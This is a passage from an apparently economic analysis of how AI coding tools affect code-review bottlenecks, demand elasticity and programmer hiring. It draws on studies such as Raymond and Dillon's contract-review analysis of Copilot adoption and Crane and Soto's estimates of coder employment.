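Here u is the share of the team's time that the tasks take up, and v measures how much they vary in length (the variance divided by the square of the average). The wait grows quickly as u approaches 1 and also grows when a few tasks take far longer than the rest.

Suppose one engineer handles a stream of tasks that each take exactly an hour by hand. With AI, the engineer spends no time drafting and 18 minutes checking each draft. But one draft in 20 contains an error that the engineer misses, and repairing the damage later takes ten hours. The average task now takes 48 minutes, 18 for checking and 30 for repairs. That is 20% less than before, but v has risen from 0 to 7.4.

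| Tasks per 100 working hours | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 90 | 4.5 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 98 | 24.5 hours | 12.2 hours |

AI makes the wait longer when the engineer has time to spare, because the occasional ten-hour repair blocks the queue, but halves it when the engineer is almost overloaded and the 20% saving matters more.

AI also raises the number of tasks the engineer can handle in 100 hours, but only from 100 to 125. If tasks arrive faster than that, the queue keeps growing. So even with instant drafting, the engineer can do the work of 1.25 people. If colleagues use AI to send twice as many tasks, the engineer could easily end up worse off than before.

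Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can let an overloaded team keep up with its work only if checking and repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand and AI handles enough of the tasks. If the engineer in the example receives 110 tasks per 100 hours, AI has to handle more than 45% of them.

In their model, reviewers with a long queue also do best by checking only the riskiest drafts, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. This is consistent with the rise in approvals without comment at the company He and colleagues studied. But Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit their model to any workplace data, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

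### Other explanations for the missing output

The GitHub results alone don't prove that review is the bottleneck. People also write code they never intend to release, such as personal tools and experiments. If AI mostly leads to more code of this kind, lines of code will rise much faster than releases even if nobody is waiting for a review. The evidence from firms is stronger on this point, because Chen and Stratton found that reviews slowed down.

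Counting releases misses any gain that goes into making each one bigger or better. Companies may also take months to release new code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the effect of interactive agents on releases grew gradually, so it may not have reached its full size after 30 weeks.

The study also covers only public projects, which leaves out the software that companies write for their own use. GitHub's internal records suggest that the study's method finds only about a quarter of the people who use autonomous agents, although it captures 73% of what those people do with them. The Jellyfish data fill part of this gap, and resolved issues are closer to useful output than releases are. But an issue can be resolved well or badly, and neither study measures quality directly.

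Companies that sell software for tracking developers report a similar pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from one of them, Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and reviews took 91% longer. More recent Faros data cover 22,000 developers and compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that in the periods of highest use, the median time in review was more than five times as long and 31% more pull requests were merged without review. These comparisons can't show that AI caused the differences.

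GitClear, another company that analyses code, also reports a fourfold difference. People who use AI every day produce about four times as much code as people who don't, but only about 12% more than they produced a year earlier. *Agentic Code Review* presents the gap between these figures as a sign of the review problem. A simpler explanation for much of it is that the most productive developers are also the keenest users of AI. GitClear thinks this inflates even the 12% figure.

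### Whether AI can also do the reviewing

If review limits output, AI that reviews code well could deliver much of the missing gain. Companies are already trying this on a large scale. GitHub's AI reviewer has completed more than 60 million reviews, and agents take part in over a fifth of all reviews on the site, according to *Agentic Code Review*.

The results so far are mixed. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Developers said that AI review helped with both speed and quality, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the number of pull requests. AI review may still help with this, because the developers with the most to review may be the most likely to use it.

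The survey also suggests why AI review may save less time than expected. Of the respondents, 71% said their own reviews had shifted towards bigger questions, such as whether a change is well designed and does what the team needs. More than half said they put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem. AI can catch small mistakes, but these bigger questions take people longer. In addition, 44% said the people writing the code now discuss the design with them less before they start.

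Respondents rated other measures as more helpful, such as giving reviewers more time and support, writing down knowledge that AI tools need, and making authors check their work before submitting it. The last measure moves work from the reviewer to the author, so it shortens the queue but uses up some of the time the author saved by using AI.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that review by agents was associated with shorter delays in projects that adopted AI gradually or moved quickly to agents, but with longer delays in projects that had rapidly adopted the earlier generation of language models. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using the same public dataset reach opposite conclusions about how often people accept pull requests written by agents and how much effort these take to review, depending on which agents and projects the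 researchers include.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing 84% of pull requests by the end, but pull requests written by AI still took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size. The company then let AI approve some changes on its own, which cut the delay for many of them. This is the strongest evidence that AI can relieve the constraint, though the company did it by removing human review of those changes rather than speeding it up.

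Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a security software company, goes further and tells its agents that humans must not review code, while the Debian open-source project requires a human to review every change. Other projects are giving up pull requests. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built a tool that lets developers write, review and merge changes within a conversation with an agent. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that such projects disappear from studies that count pull requests. If the teams that have adapted best to agents are the first to stop using pull requests, those studies will increasingly understate what AI can do.

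DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* asks whether the loss between code and releases is a basic limit of software engineering or a sign that companies haven't yet adapted. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers behind the GitHub study expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. But removing one bottleneck may only expose the next. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but that verification, review and security now do. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, which reports her talk, adds product decisions, legal compliance and the release process to the list. Some of these depend on customers, regulators or other departments, so a faster programmer can do little to speed them up.

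## From output per worker to the number of workers: the part played by demand

If a company gets past its bottlenecks and each worker produces four times as much finished, saleable work, it may need a quarter of its staff, all of them, or more than it has now, depending on how much more it can sell. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one employee to oversee them. One worker then does the job of four, and the other three jobs disappear because cheaper checkout hardly changes how much people buy.

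### If the price falls as much as the labour cost

The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is 0, people buy the same amount at any price. If e is 1, they buy just enough more when the price falls to keep their total spending the same, and if e is above 1, their total spending rises.

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses this to work out when higher productivity creates jobs. In the simplest version, labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers. If output per worker rises by a factor A, each unit takes 1 ÷ A as much labour, so the price falls to 1 ÷ A of its old level. If the elasticity stays the same as the price falls, the quantity sold rises by a factor of A^e. Dividing that by output per worker gives:

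**new employment ÷ old employment = A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)**

For a fourfold gain in output per worker, the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | Output, as a factor | Employment, as a factor | A team of four becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Technical progress reduces employment if the elasticity of demand is below 1 and increases it if the elasticity is above 1. Bessen points out that rapid progress therefore doesn't necessarily destroy jobs. When the elasticity is above 1, faster progress creates jobs faster.

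### If the faster work is only part of the price

Most prices also cover things that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as sales staff, offices, equipment and profit. If the labour that AI speeds up accounts for a share s of the price, and the other costs per unit don't change, the price falls only to 1 − s + s ÷ A of its old level. The formula becomes:

**new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − s + s ÷ A)^(−e) ÷ A**

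Suppose a software product sells for $100, of which $40 pays programmers. If each programmer produces four times as much, that $40 falls to $10 and the price falls to $70, a 30% cut. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 1.7 times as much. The company then needs 1.7 ÷ 4, or about 43%, of its current programmers, whereas the simple formula gives twice the current number. To keep them all, it would have to sell four times as much after the 30% price cut, which requires an elasticity of about 3.9.

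| Share of price that pays for the faster labour | New price, % of old | Employment if e = 0.5 | If e = 1 | If e = 1.5 | Elasticity needed to keep all staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 200% | 1 |
| 70% | 48% | 36% | 53% | 76% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 70% | 30% | 36% | 43% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 85% | 27% | 29% | 32% | 8.5 |

These figures leave out the cost of AI. If AI costs $5 per unit, the price falls only to $75, and the company needs 38% of its programmers.

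A small productivity gain can raise employment in a market where a large one would reduce it. With a 40% share and an elasticity of 3, a 1.5-fold gain in output per programmer raises employment by 2%, but a fourfold gain cuts it by 27%. The price can't fall below $60, so beyond some point further productivity gains attract few new customers. Evidence that programmers kept their jobs after a modest gain therefore doesn't show that they would keep them after a fourfold one.

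The rest of the company may grow even as the number of programmers shrinks. Suppose the other $60 pays for salespeople and support staff who earn the same wages as the programmers, and AI doesn't speed up their work. For every 100 employees at the start, the number of programmers falls by more than half, from 40 to 17, but the number of other staff rises from 60 to 102, so total employment grows by about a fifth.

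### Jevons' paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Each unit of power took less coal, but power became so much cheaper that people used far more of it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes much of the cautious optimism about AI and jobs to this "Jevons paradox". Arachne's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, for example, argues that demand is much more elastic than people think and that AI will therefore increase demand for human labour in general.

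In the simple formula, Jevons' paradox is the case where the elasticity is above 1, with coal in place of labour. *Helping People Choose Careers* adds that, for jobs to grow, the worker must also be hard for technology to replace. A more efficient steam engine still burned coal, but if AI can do a whole job by itself, the firm can increase its sales by any amount without hiring anyone.

The paradox is also less likely when labour is only part of the price. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies the idea to AI systems that check business transactions, warns against treating it as a law. Use may hardly grow if people have little need for more. The same may happen if fitting AI into the work and reviewing its output costs more than running it, because demand depends on the total cost of a usable result.

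In the $100 software example, demand is elastic and people use 70% more software, but the company still needs fewer than half as many programmers. So even strong growth in software use wouldn't show that Jevons' paradox holds for programmers.

Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* takes employment data as a sign that employers' demand for human work is elastic, but steady employment could also mean that output per worker has barely risen. Studies of firms so far have found only small gains in finished work.

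### Cloth, steel, farming and accounting

Cotton is the best-known case of demand growing faster than productivity. Bessen reports that output per worker in US cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the 19th century, while Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Leaving trade aside, the industry needed about three times as much labour as before. Steel and car making also added workers for decades while productivity grew quickly.

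Later, all three industries shed workers. US makers of woven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen attributes some of the losses to foreign trade but most of those since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. His rough estimates of the elasticity fall steeply:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
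|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy only the clothes they need most. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes and then curtains. Once they have nearly all the cloth they want, a further price cut sells little more. The estimates assume one shape of demand curve, fitted to each industry's history, and leave out competing products, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact values.

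A falling elasticity of demand makes a large difference to employment when output per worker rises fourfold. Suppose labour is the only cost and the elasticity starts at 2 but falls in proportion to the price, as it does in one of the demand curves Bessen considers. Doubling output per worker then raises employment by 36%. Quadrupling it raises employment by only 12%, whereas with a constant elasticity of 2 employment would have quadrupled. A tenfold gain cuts employment by about 40%.

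Farming shows that an industry's share of employment can fall without unusually fast growth in output per worker. Between the mid-19th century and the early 20th, output per worker in US corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3–2.6% a year, slightly more slowly than the 3% in cotton textiles. But farming's share of employment fell while textiles added workers. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so demand for food grew too slowly to keep the same share of workers on farms.

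Growth in an industry can also hide losses in an occupation. Tawil reports that wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply after mechanised looms spread in the early 19th century, and cites this as a case of relatively fixed demand. Bessen's figures for American cotton suggest instead that hand weavers lost work because the new looms did their main task. Demand for cloth grew enormously, but most of the new jobs were in mills.

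Technology has rarely eliminated a whole occupation. Bessen examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others shrank because people stopped wanting the service or because another technology made it obsolete. In most jobs, machines took over only some of the tasks, so demand still affected how many workers employers needed. More capable AI may not follow that pattern.

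Accounting is closer to today's office work. In a widely cited study, Frey and Osborne estimated a probability of at least 97% that computers would take over accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. But the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that US employment in these services doubled from 0.6 million in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2024, growing more than twice as fast as employment outside farming.

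This count covers only firms that sell accounting services, so some of the growth may have come from other companies outsourcing work their own bookkeepers used to do. It also doesn't measure how much software raised each accountant's output. The industry grew despite decades of automation, but that doesn't show that demand would absorb a fourfold gain in output per worker.

### Demand for software and legal services

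Good estimates of the price elasticity of software are hard to find, but Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, offers indirect evidence. Inflation-adjusted US software output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, or about 4% a year, while total output grew by about 9.3% a year. The number of developers also grew, reaching 2.5 million in February 2026.

If output grew at that rate throughout, it rose about sevenfold while output per developer rose 2.5-fold. This would imply an elasticity of about 2 only if prices fell in step with productivity and nothing else increased demand. But over the same years smartphones and cloud computing created many new uses for software, which would have raised sales even at unchanged prices, and the calculation can't separate this effect from that of falling prices.

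Bessen argues from this history that a further 50% gain in productivity should also add jobs. A fourfold gain would be larger than developers' total gain in those 22 years. Bessen accepts that the pattern could break if customers no longer wanted new or better software, as happened with cloth. In the app stores, the number of new apps has surged but their total use has not, which suggests that this can happen in part of the market. However, businesses buy much of their software elsewhere.

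Terms.Law's *The Question Every Lawyer Should Be Asking* puts the elasticity of demand for legal services at about 0.4, citing a 1975 paper. At that elasticity, a fourfold gain in output per lawyer would cut the number of lawyers to 44% of its old level even if the whole price fell in proportion to labour cost, and to 29% if lawyers' labour were 40% of the price. But the estimate is 50 years old and predates most legal software, so it is a poor guide to how clients would respond to AI.

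Tawil quotes the economist David Autor's view that demand for healthcare, education and computer code "appears almost limitless", but doubts that companies would sue twice as often if lawyers cost half as much. Demand for lawyers in lawsuits could still be more elastic than a survey of individual clients would suggest, because when one side spends more on lawyers, the other side often has to do the same.

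Cheaper expertise can also lead people to do the work themselves. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) studied US federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. The share in which someone appeared without a lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades but reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Relative to prisoners' cases in the same districts, the share rose by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends.

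Not all of these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 80% of the time, while someone acting alone wins 50% of the time and does paperwork that takes $6,000 worth of effort. A person with $10,000 at stake gains $2,000 on average by hiring the lawyer and loses $1,000 by acting alone. A person with $5,000 at stake loses on average either way, so doesn't bring a case. If AI cuts the cost of the paperwork to $1,500, both people do best by acting alone. The first no longer hires the lawyer, and the second brings a case that would not have reached court before.

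Zhang and colleagues found that households' inflation-adjusted spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, so people handling legal matters without a lawyer have not caused a broad fall in paid legal work. Software customers could also start doing the work themselves, using agents to build programs they would once have bought. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites evidence that demand has weakened for freelance work that is easy to automate, but notes that the work may have changed or gone to other suppliers.

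### Profit, competitors, new tasks and wages

The formulas assume that firms pass on all their savings to customers. If a firm leaves its price unchanged and keeps the savings as profit, customers have no reason to buy more, so a fourfold gain in output per worker cuts the staff it needs to a quarter, whatever the elasticity. If the software company in the example passes on only half of its $30 saving, the price falls to $85 and it needs 32% of its programmers instead of 43%.

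In law, prices can rise even as expertise gets cheaper. In 2025 the largest US law firms reported 13% more revenue on nearly the same number of billable hours, while demand grew faster at cheaper firms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may help cheaper firms win work from the clients who care most about price. The top firms' remaining clients are less likely to leave over a higher fee, so those firms can charge more. Zhang and colleagues also note that much of this shift to cheaper firms began before generative AI.

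A firm that cuts its price can also win customers from competitors, so its own sales may respond far more strongly to the cut than sales across the whole market. Suppose four equal firms employ 100 workers each, in a market where total sales never change. If one firm adopts AI, quadruples its output per worker and takes all of the others' customers, it keeps all 100 of its workers, but total employment falls from 400 to 100.

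A study of the adopter alone would find no job losses. Raymond and Dillon (2026) warn in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that effects across the market could be more negative than those at the firms they studied. The same caution applies to Ermacora's staffing business, which nearly doubled in size without adding to its recruiting and matching teams. Some of its new clients may have come from agencies that then needed fewer people.

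AI can also create work that did not exist before. The National Academies cite an estimate that more than 60% of current US employment is in job specialties that have appeared since 1940. In a study that Tawil cites, Finnish firms that adopted new industrial machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, because they used it to make new products rather than to replace workers. But some of that growth may have come from taking business away from competitors. The new US specialties also took 80 years to appear, so new kinds of work may come too late for someone who loses a job this year.

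New tasks may also go to different people. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) separate a productivity effect, which changes a firm's demand for all its workers, from changes in which tasks each group of workers does. A firm can therefore grow and still need fewer of one kind of worker.

Finally, wages may change. If pay quadrupled along with output per worker, the labour cost per unit would stay the same, so the price would not fall and the firm would need only a quarter of its staff. But the National Academies note that US wages have grown more slowly than productivity over the past 20–30 years, which leaves room for lower prices or higher profits.

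Lower pay can save some jobs by cutting the price further, but not many if demand is inelastic. With a fourfold gain, an elasticity of 0.5 and labour as the only cost, a 10% pay cut raises the share of staff the firm needs only from 50% to 53%. Workers can also lose income without losing their jobs. Satellite navigation and ride-hailing apps made London taxi drivers' hard-won knowledge of the streets less valuable. Their earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived, but the National Academies report that there are as many of these drivers as ever.

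## Hiring and employment of programmers after AI coding tools

A firm that needs fewer programmers can dismiss some or hire fewer new ones. Hiring fewer is cheaper because the firm pays no severance, and it can resume recruiting if the AI works less well than expected. The first effects of AI on employment should therefore appear in hiring, and may not show up in layoff announcements or headcounts.

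### Why comparing adopters with other firms misleads

Raymond and Dillon studied what happened to hiring when large companies bought the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The 5,414 firms in the study have about 8,300 employees on average and together employ 38% of US programmers. The researchers matched GitHub's records of when each firm bought Copilot to job histories for January 2021 to June 2025, drawn mostly from LinkedIn profiles. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub.

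Comparing firms that adopted Copilot with firms that didn't gives contradictory answers about whether AI destroys or creates jobs. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, adopters' hiring of technical workers, such as software, data and security engineers, fell by about 10% relative to other firms, but their technical headcount rose by about 7%.

Both results arose because the firms that later bought Copilot had hired unusually heavily in 2021. This left them with more staff, and their hiring fell more steeply when it returned to normal. Technical hiring also began falling across the whole sample in March 2022, ten months before large companies could buy Copilot, as US interest rates started to rise.

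### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon got around this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. All the firms already paid for GitHub's code storage service, and about once a year, each firm's purchasing staff meet GitHub's sales team to review the contract. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve Copilot before developers can install it. A review brings these people together anyway, so it is the easiest time to add Copilot.

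The researchers used the review schedule as it stood in December 2022, a month before Copilot launched for businesses, so nobody had chosen the dates with AI in mind. Most of the dates go back to when a firm first signed up, years earlier. A firm with a review in February 2023 got an easy chance to adopt Copilot eight months before a firm with a review in October, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. Comparing the two firms during those eight months is similar to a trial in which chance decides who gets AI first.

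The reviews affected when firms adopted Copilot. About 4% of firms without it bought it each month leading up to their review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

A review therefore changed the decision at only about one firm in five, which dilutes its effect on average hiring. To find the effect on the firms that adopted because of the review, Raymond and Dillon divide:

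**effect of adopting = effect of a review on hiring ÷ effect of a review on the chance of adopting**

Four quarters after a review, technical hiring was about 7% lower and the chance of having Copilot was 21.5 percentage points higher. Dividing the change in the natural logarithm of hiring by the change in the chance of having Copilot gives −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.34, which corresponds to a 29% fall in hiring.

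The division works only if reviews affect hiring through Copilot and in no other way. If firms also set their hiring budgets at these reviews, the method would blame Copilot for the cuts and make them look about five times as large. Raymond and Dillon checked for this in several ways:

- Hiring of accountants did not fall after reviews, which suggests that firms were not freezing all office hiring.
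- Firms with early reviews tended to be larger, because GitHub's sales staff had pursued the biggest customers early in the year. Allowing for different trends by firm size and industry barely changed the results.
- Reviews held before Copilot existed had no significant effect on technical hiring.

The last check is weaker than the others because it follows firms for only two quarters after each review, and the fall in hiring after the real reviews appeared mainly in the third and fourth quarters. At two quarters, hiring had fallen by an estimated 3% after the earlier reviews and 5% after the real ones, and neither estimate is statistically significant.

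The 29% applies only to firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. It leaves out enthusiasts that bought it without waiting for a review and firms that didn't want it even after one. It is also weak evidence about small companies, such as the consulting firm P3 Adaptive, which hired its first developers because AI had made them worth paying for. The data end before Anthropic and Cursor launched business versions of their coding agents, so the figure applies to an earlier kind of tool.

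### Fewer hires but no clear rise in departures

At these firms, a 29% fall means hiring about 39 technical workers a quarter instead of 55. The confidence interval is wide, from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The evidence that reviews themselves reduced hiring is stronger. In monthly data, hiring was 7.6% lower a year after a review, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Average technical hiring across the sample fell from about 55 a quarter in 2022 to 39 in 2024. Copilot can't explain all of that fall, because hiring also dropped at firms that never adopted it. Raymond and Dillon estimate that it accounts for 10% to 51% of the fall. The low estimate applies the diluted effect of a review to every firm, and the high one assumes that all adopters responded as strongly as those that adopted because of a review.

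Firms also advertised fewer technical jobs, while each advert stayed open about as long as before. This suggests they wanted fewer people, not that they struggled to find candidates with AI skills. The limited data show no sign of firms moving work to India, their most common offshore location.

Raymond and Dillon found no significant rise in separations, which include resignations and dismissals. Across all firms that had a review, the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. For the firms that adopted because of the review, the estimate is a 17% rise, but the interval runs from a 28% fall to an 89% rise. Some of these firms may have dismissed people without the study detecting it.

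Raymond and Dillon cite research on earlier automation showing that the adoption of robots in German factories mostly hurt young people looking for their first job, whereas automation in the Netherlands pushed out existing workers. Copilot's early effects look more like those in Germany.

### Why novices gain the most speed but lose the most hiring

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, with an interval from a 72% fall to a 1% rise. The estimate for experienced engineers is a 15% fall, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

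The pattern across roles makes the difference between juniors and seniors more convincing. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions from before Copilot and estimate how much of each job was coding. The share ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products. Estimated junior hiring fell in each of the four roles with the most coding and rose in each of the four with the least, while experienced hiring showed no such pattern. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding, and the estimates imply that adoption cut this to 52%.

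This seems to conflict with the early experiments, in which novices usually gained the most from AI. But the people in those experiments already had a job and a set of tasks, so the results couldn't show whether an employer would still want as many novices. That depends on whether work for junior staff grows as fast as the amount each of them can complete.

Suppose four junior engineers each complete 25 small coding tasks a month, or 100 in all. With AI, each can complete 35. If the team still has 100 tasks for them, it needs 2.9 juniors. If senior engineers also use AI and do 30 of those tasks themselves, it needs only two. The team would keep all four juniors only if it had 140 tasks a month for them, and it would need even more tasks if AI raised their output further.

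Senior engineers' work is harder to hand over to AI because it combines coding with system design, business judgement and responsibility for the result. Junior engineers more often write well-defined pieces of code that someone else can specify and check. Faster juniors may also be worth less to a team whose seniors are already struggling to review all the code they receive.

Firms may have acted partly on expectations. A manager who thinks AI will soon do junior work has a reason to leave a junior post empty, even if AI has not yet saved any time. Raymond and Dillon can't separate the effect of expectations from a response to real productivity gains. Hiring could recover if those expectations were too high, or if hiring fewer juniors now leads to a shortage of experienced engineers in a few years.

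Firms seem to have become choosier about experienced engineers. After a review, the ones they hired had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree than the usual 8.7, and the share with a graduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. External hires into these jobs fell by about 13%, while internal appointments did not change significantly. But the 1.3-year gain is an average over all firms that had a review. If it came entirely from the one in five that adopted because of the review, their new engineers would have had almost seven extra years of experience. This is hard to believe, so chance has probably exaggerated the gain.

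Some of the juniors these firms did not hire may have joined smaller companies or taken technical jobs with less coding, so the number of junior programmers across the economy may have fallen by much less than 40%.

### Programmers in the US economy as a whole

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate to look for an effect on the whole occupation. They counted as coders everyone in the occupations where programming matters most, such as software developers and database administrators. There were about 5.8 million coders when ChatGPT came out. Their number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards.

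Coder employment is still rising, but something other than AI could explain why its growth has slowed. Coders work disproportionately in technology companies, many of which had a difficult 2022. To account for this, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would be if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed constant while the industry grew or shrank.

For example, suppose 60% of coders work in computer services, where all other jobs grow by 5% in a year, and 40% work in banking, where other jobs grow by 1%. If coding jobs grew at the same rate as other jobs in each industry, the number of coders would grow by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4%. If it grows by only 0.4%, the difference of 3 percentage points must come from something that affected coders more than their colleagues.

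Coder employment grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than this benchmark before ChatGPT, and about 4 points more slowly afterwards. Crane and Soto attribute the difference of about 3 points a year to something specific to coding jobs. Over three years it adds up to about 500,000 jobs, or 9% of the total. They don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many of the people who would have held these jobs will have found other work, perhaps work that also uses their coding skills.

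The benchmark also takes each industry's growth as given. Crane and Soto tested the method on bank tellers, whose number in the US stayed roughly flat as cash machines spread. Banking as a whole grew much faster, partly because branches became cheaper, so the method finds a large negative effect on tellers. AI could likewise reduce the number of coders per project while making software firms grow, and the benchmark would measure only the first effect.

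Crane and Soto's method removes the effect of rising interest rates or falling demand only if these affect all jobs in an industry equally. If technology firms had hired too many programmers in particular during the pandemic, a later correction would look like an effect of AI. A 2022 change in US tax law could also have slowed the hiring of coders, because it made companies spread the deduction for software development, including developers' salaries, over several years. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown in industries with few coders, where the tax change should matter less, but they don't consider the question settled.

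The timing only partly supports AI as the cause. The gap between coder employment and the benchmark widened mainly from mid-2024, after companies had had time to react to ChatGPT. But a statistical test for sudden changes in the gap finds one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that this change reflects the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI.

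The size of the gap is also uncertain. When Crane and Soto made the group of coders 25% larger or smaller, about half of the results lost statistical significance. A benchmark built on payroll data might also show a smaller gap, leaving less to attribute to AI. In industries with many coders, the existing benchmark's annual growth slowed by only 2.7 percentage points after ChatGPT. Payroll counts of all staff in roughly the same industries slowed by almost 5 points, from growing 3.8% a year before the pandemic to shrinking 1% a year after ChatGPT. This comparison is rough because the payroll counts include the coders themselves.

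Self-employment also complicates the figures. Crane and Soto take coders' share of all employment from the household survey and apply it to payroll totals, which exclude the self-employed. Their main results do not show whether coders have left company jobs to freelance or found start-ups. If many have, companies could employ fewer coders than the totals suggest, though those who left would still be programming.

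### How long a hiring slowdown takes to reduce headcount

Large falls in hiring have only a small effect on headcount at first. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's study has 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month. Across all firms that had a review, hiring was 7.6% lower after a year, or about 1.35 fewer people a month. If hiring had been that low all year, the average firm would have hired 16 fewer people, or 2% of its technical staff. The measured fall in technical headcount was 1.6%, too small to distinguish from zero.

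Dividing by the effect on adoption, as before, suggests that technical headcount fell by about 8% at the firms that adopted because of a review. This estimate is very uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 11%, but not with a fall of 75%.

The effect grows over time if hiring stays low. Take a firm with 1,000 programmers, of whom 2% leave each month, close to the average for all staff at the firms in the study. The firm has to hire 20 a month to stay the same size. If it hires fewer and the same percentage keep leaving, headcount falls as follows:

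| Cut in hiring | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 938 | 889 | 796 | 710 |
| 75% | 839 | 712 | 473 | 250 |
| 100% | 785 | 616 | 298 | 0 |

If one worker with AI could do the job of four, a firm with 1,000 programmers and no additional work would need only 250. If it stopped hiring but dismissed no one, it would take almost six years to shrink to that size. It could take longer if many firms cut hiring at once, because programmers would have fewer jobs to leave for. Steady headcount a year or two after a firm adopts AI is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that one worker can do the job of four.

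Hiring is a more informative test. A firm that expected to need only a quarter of its programmers would have little reason to hire more, but the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study still hired about 39 technical workers every three months. A permanent 29% cut in hiring would eventually shrink the firm in the table from 1,000 programmers to 710. If those 710 did the same work as the original 1,000, output per worker would be 1.4 times as high, well below the fourfold increase needed for one worker to do the job of four.

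Crane and Soto's estimate of 9% fewer coder jobs after three years is also far below 75%, though it averages over many employers that had barely begun to use AI. Both studies mostly cover AI assistants, and agents could have larger effects. But Chen and Stratton's data to March 2026 rule out anything close to a 75% cut in engineers at firms that adopted agents.

### Job postings since coding agents arrived

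More recent data cover job postings, which respond faster than headcount. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, reports that US postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. If agents had let firms keep only a quarter of their developers, postings for developers should have collapsed.

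The size of the rebound depends on the starting date. FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes the same index as *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, with February 2020 set to 100. The index was at 66 and still falling in early February 2025. By May 2026 it was at 72, a rise of about 9%. Postings were still more than a quarter below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs had returned to theirs.

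Senior roles account for 71% of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title account for 37%, with some overlap. In April 2026, more than 47% of developer postings mentioned AI in the text, according to Fortune (2026). So the recovery has done much less for the junior engineers whom companies that adopted Copilot stopped hiring.

Other occupations show a similar turnaround. Between May 2022 and May 2026, job postings fell most in the occupations whose tasks AI can do best, but in the final year those occupations generally recovered most. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that AI agents may have changed AI's effect from destroying jobs to creating them. However, the occupations where postings had fallen most also had the most room to recover, and the comparison does not control for anything else that changed.

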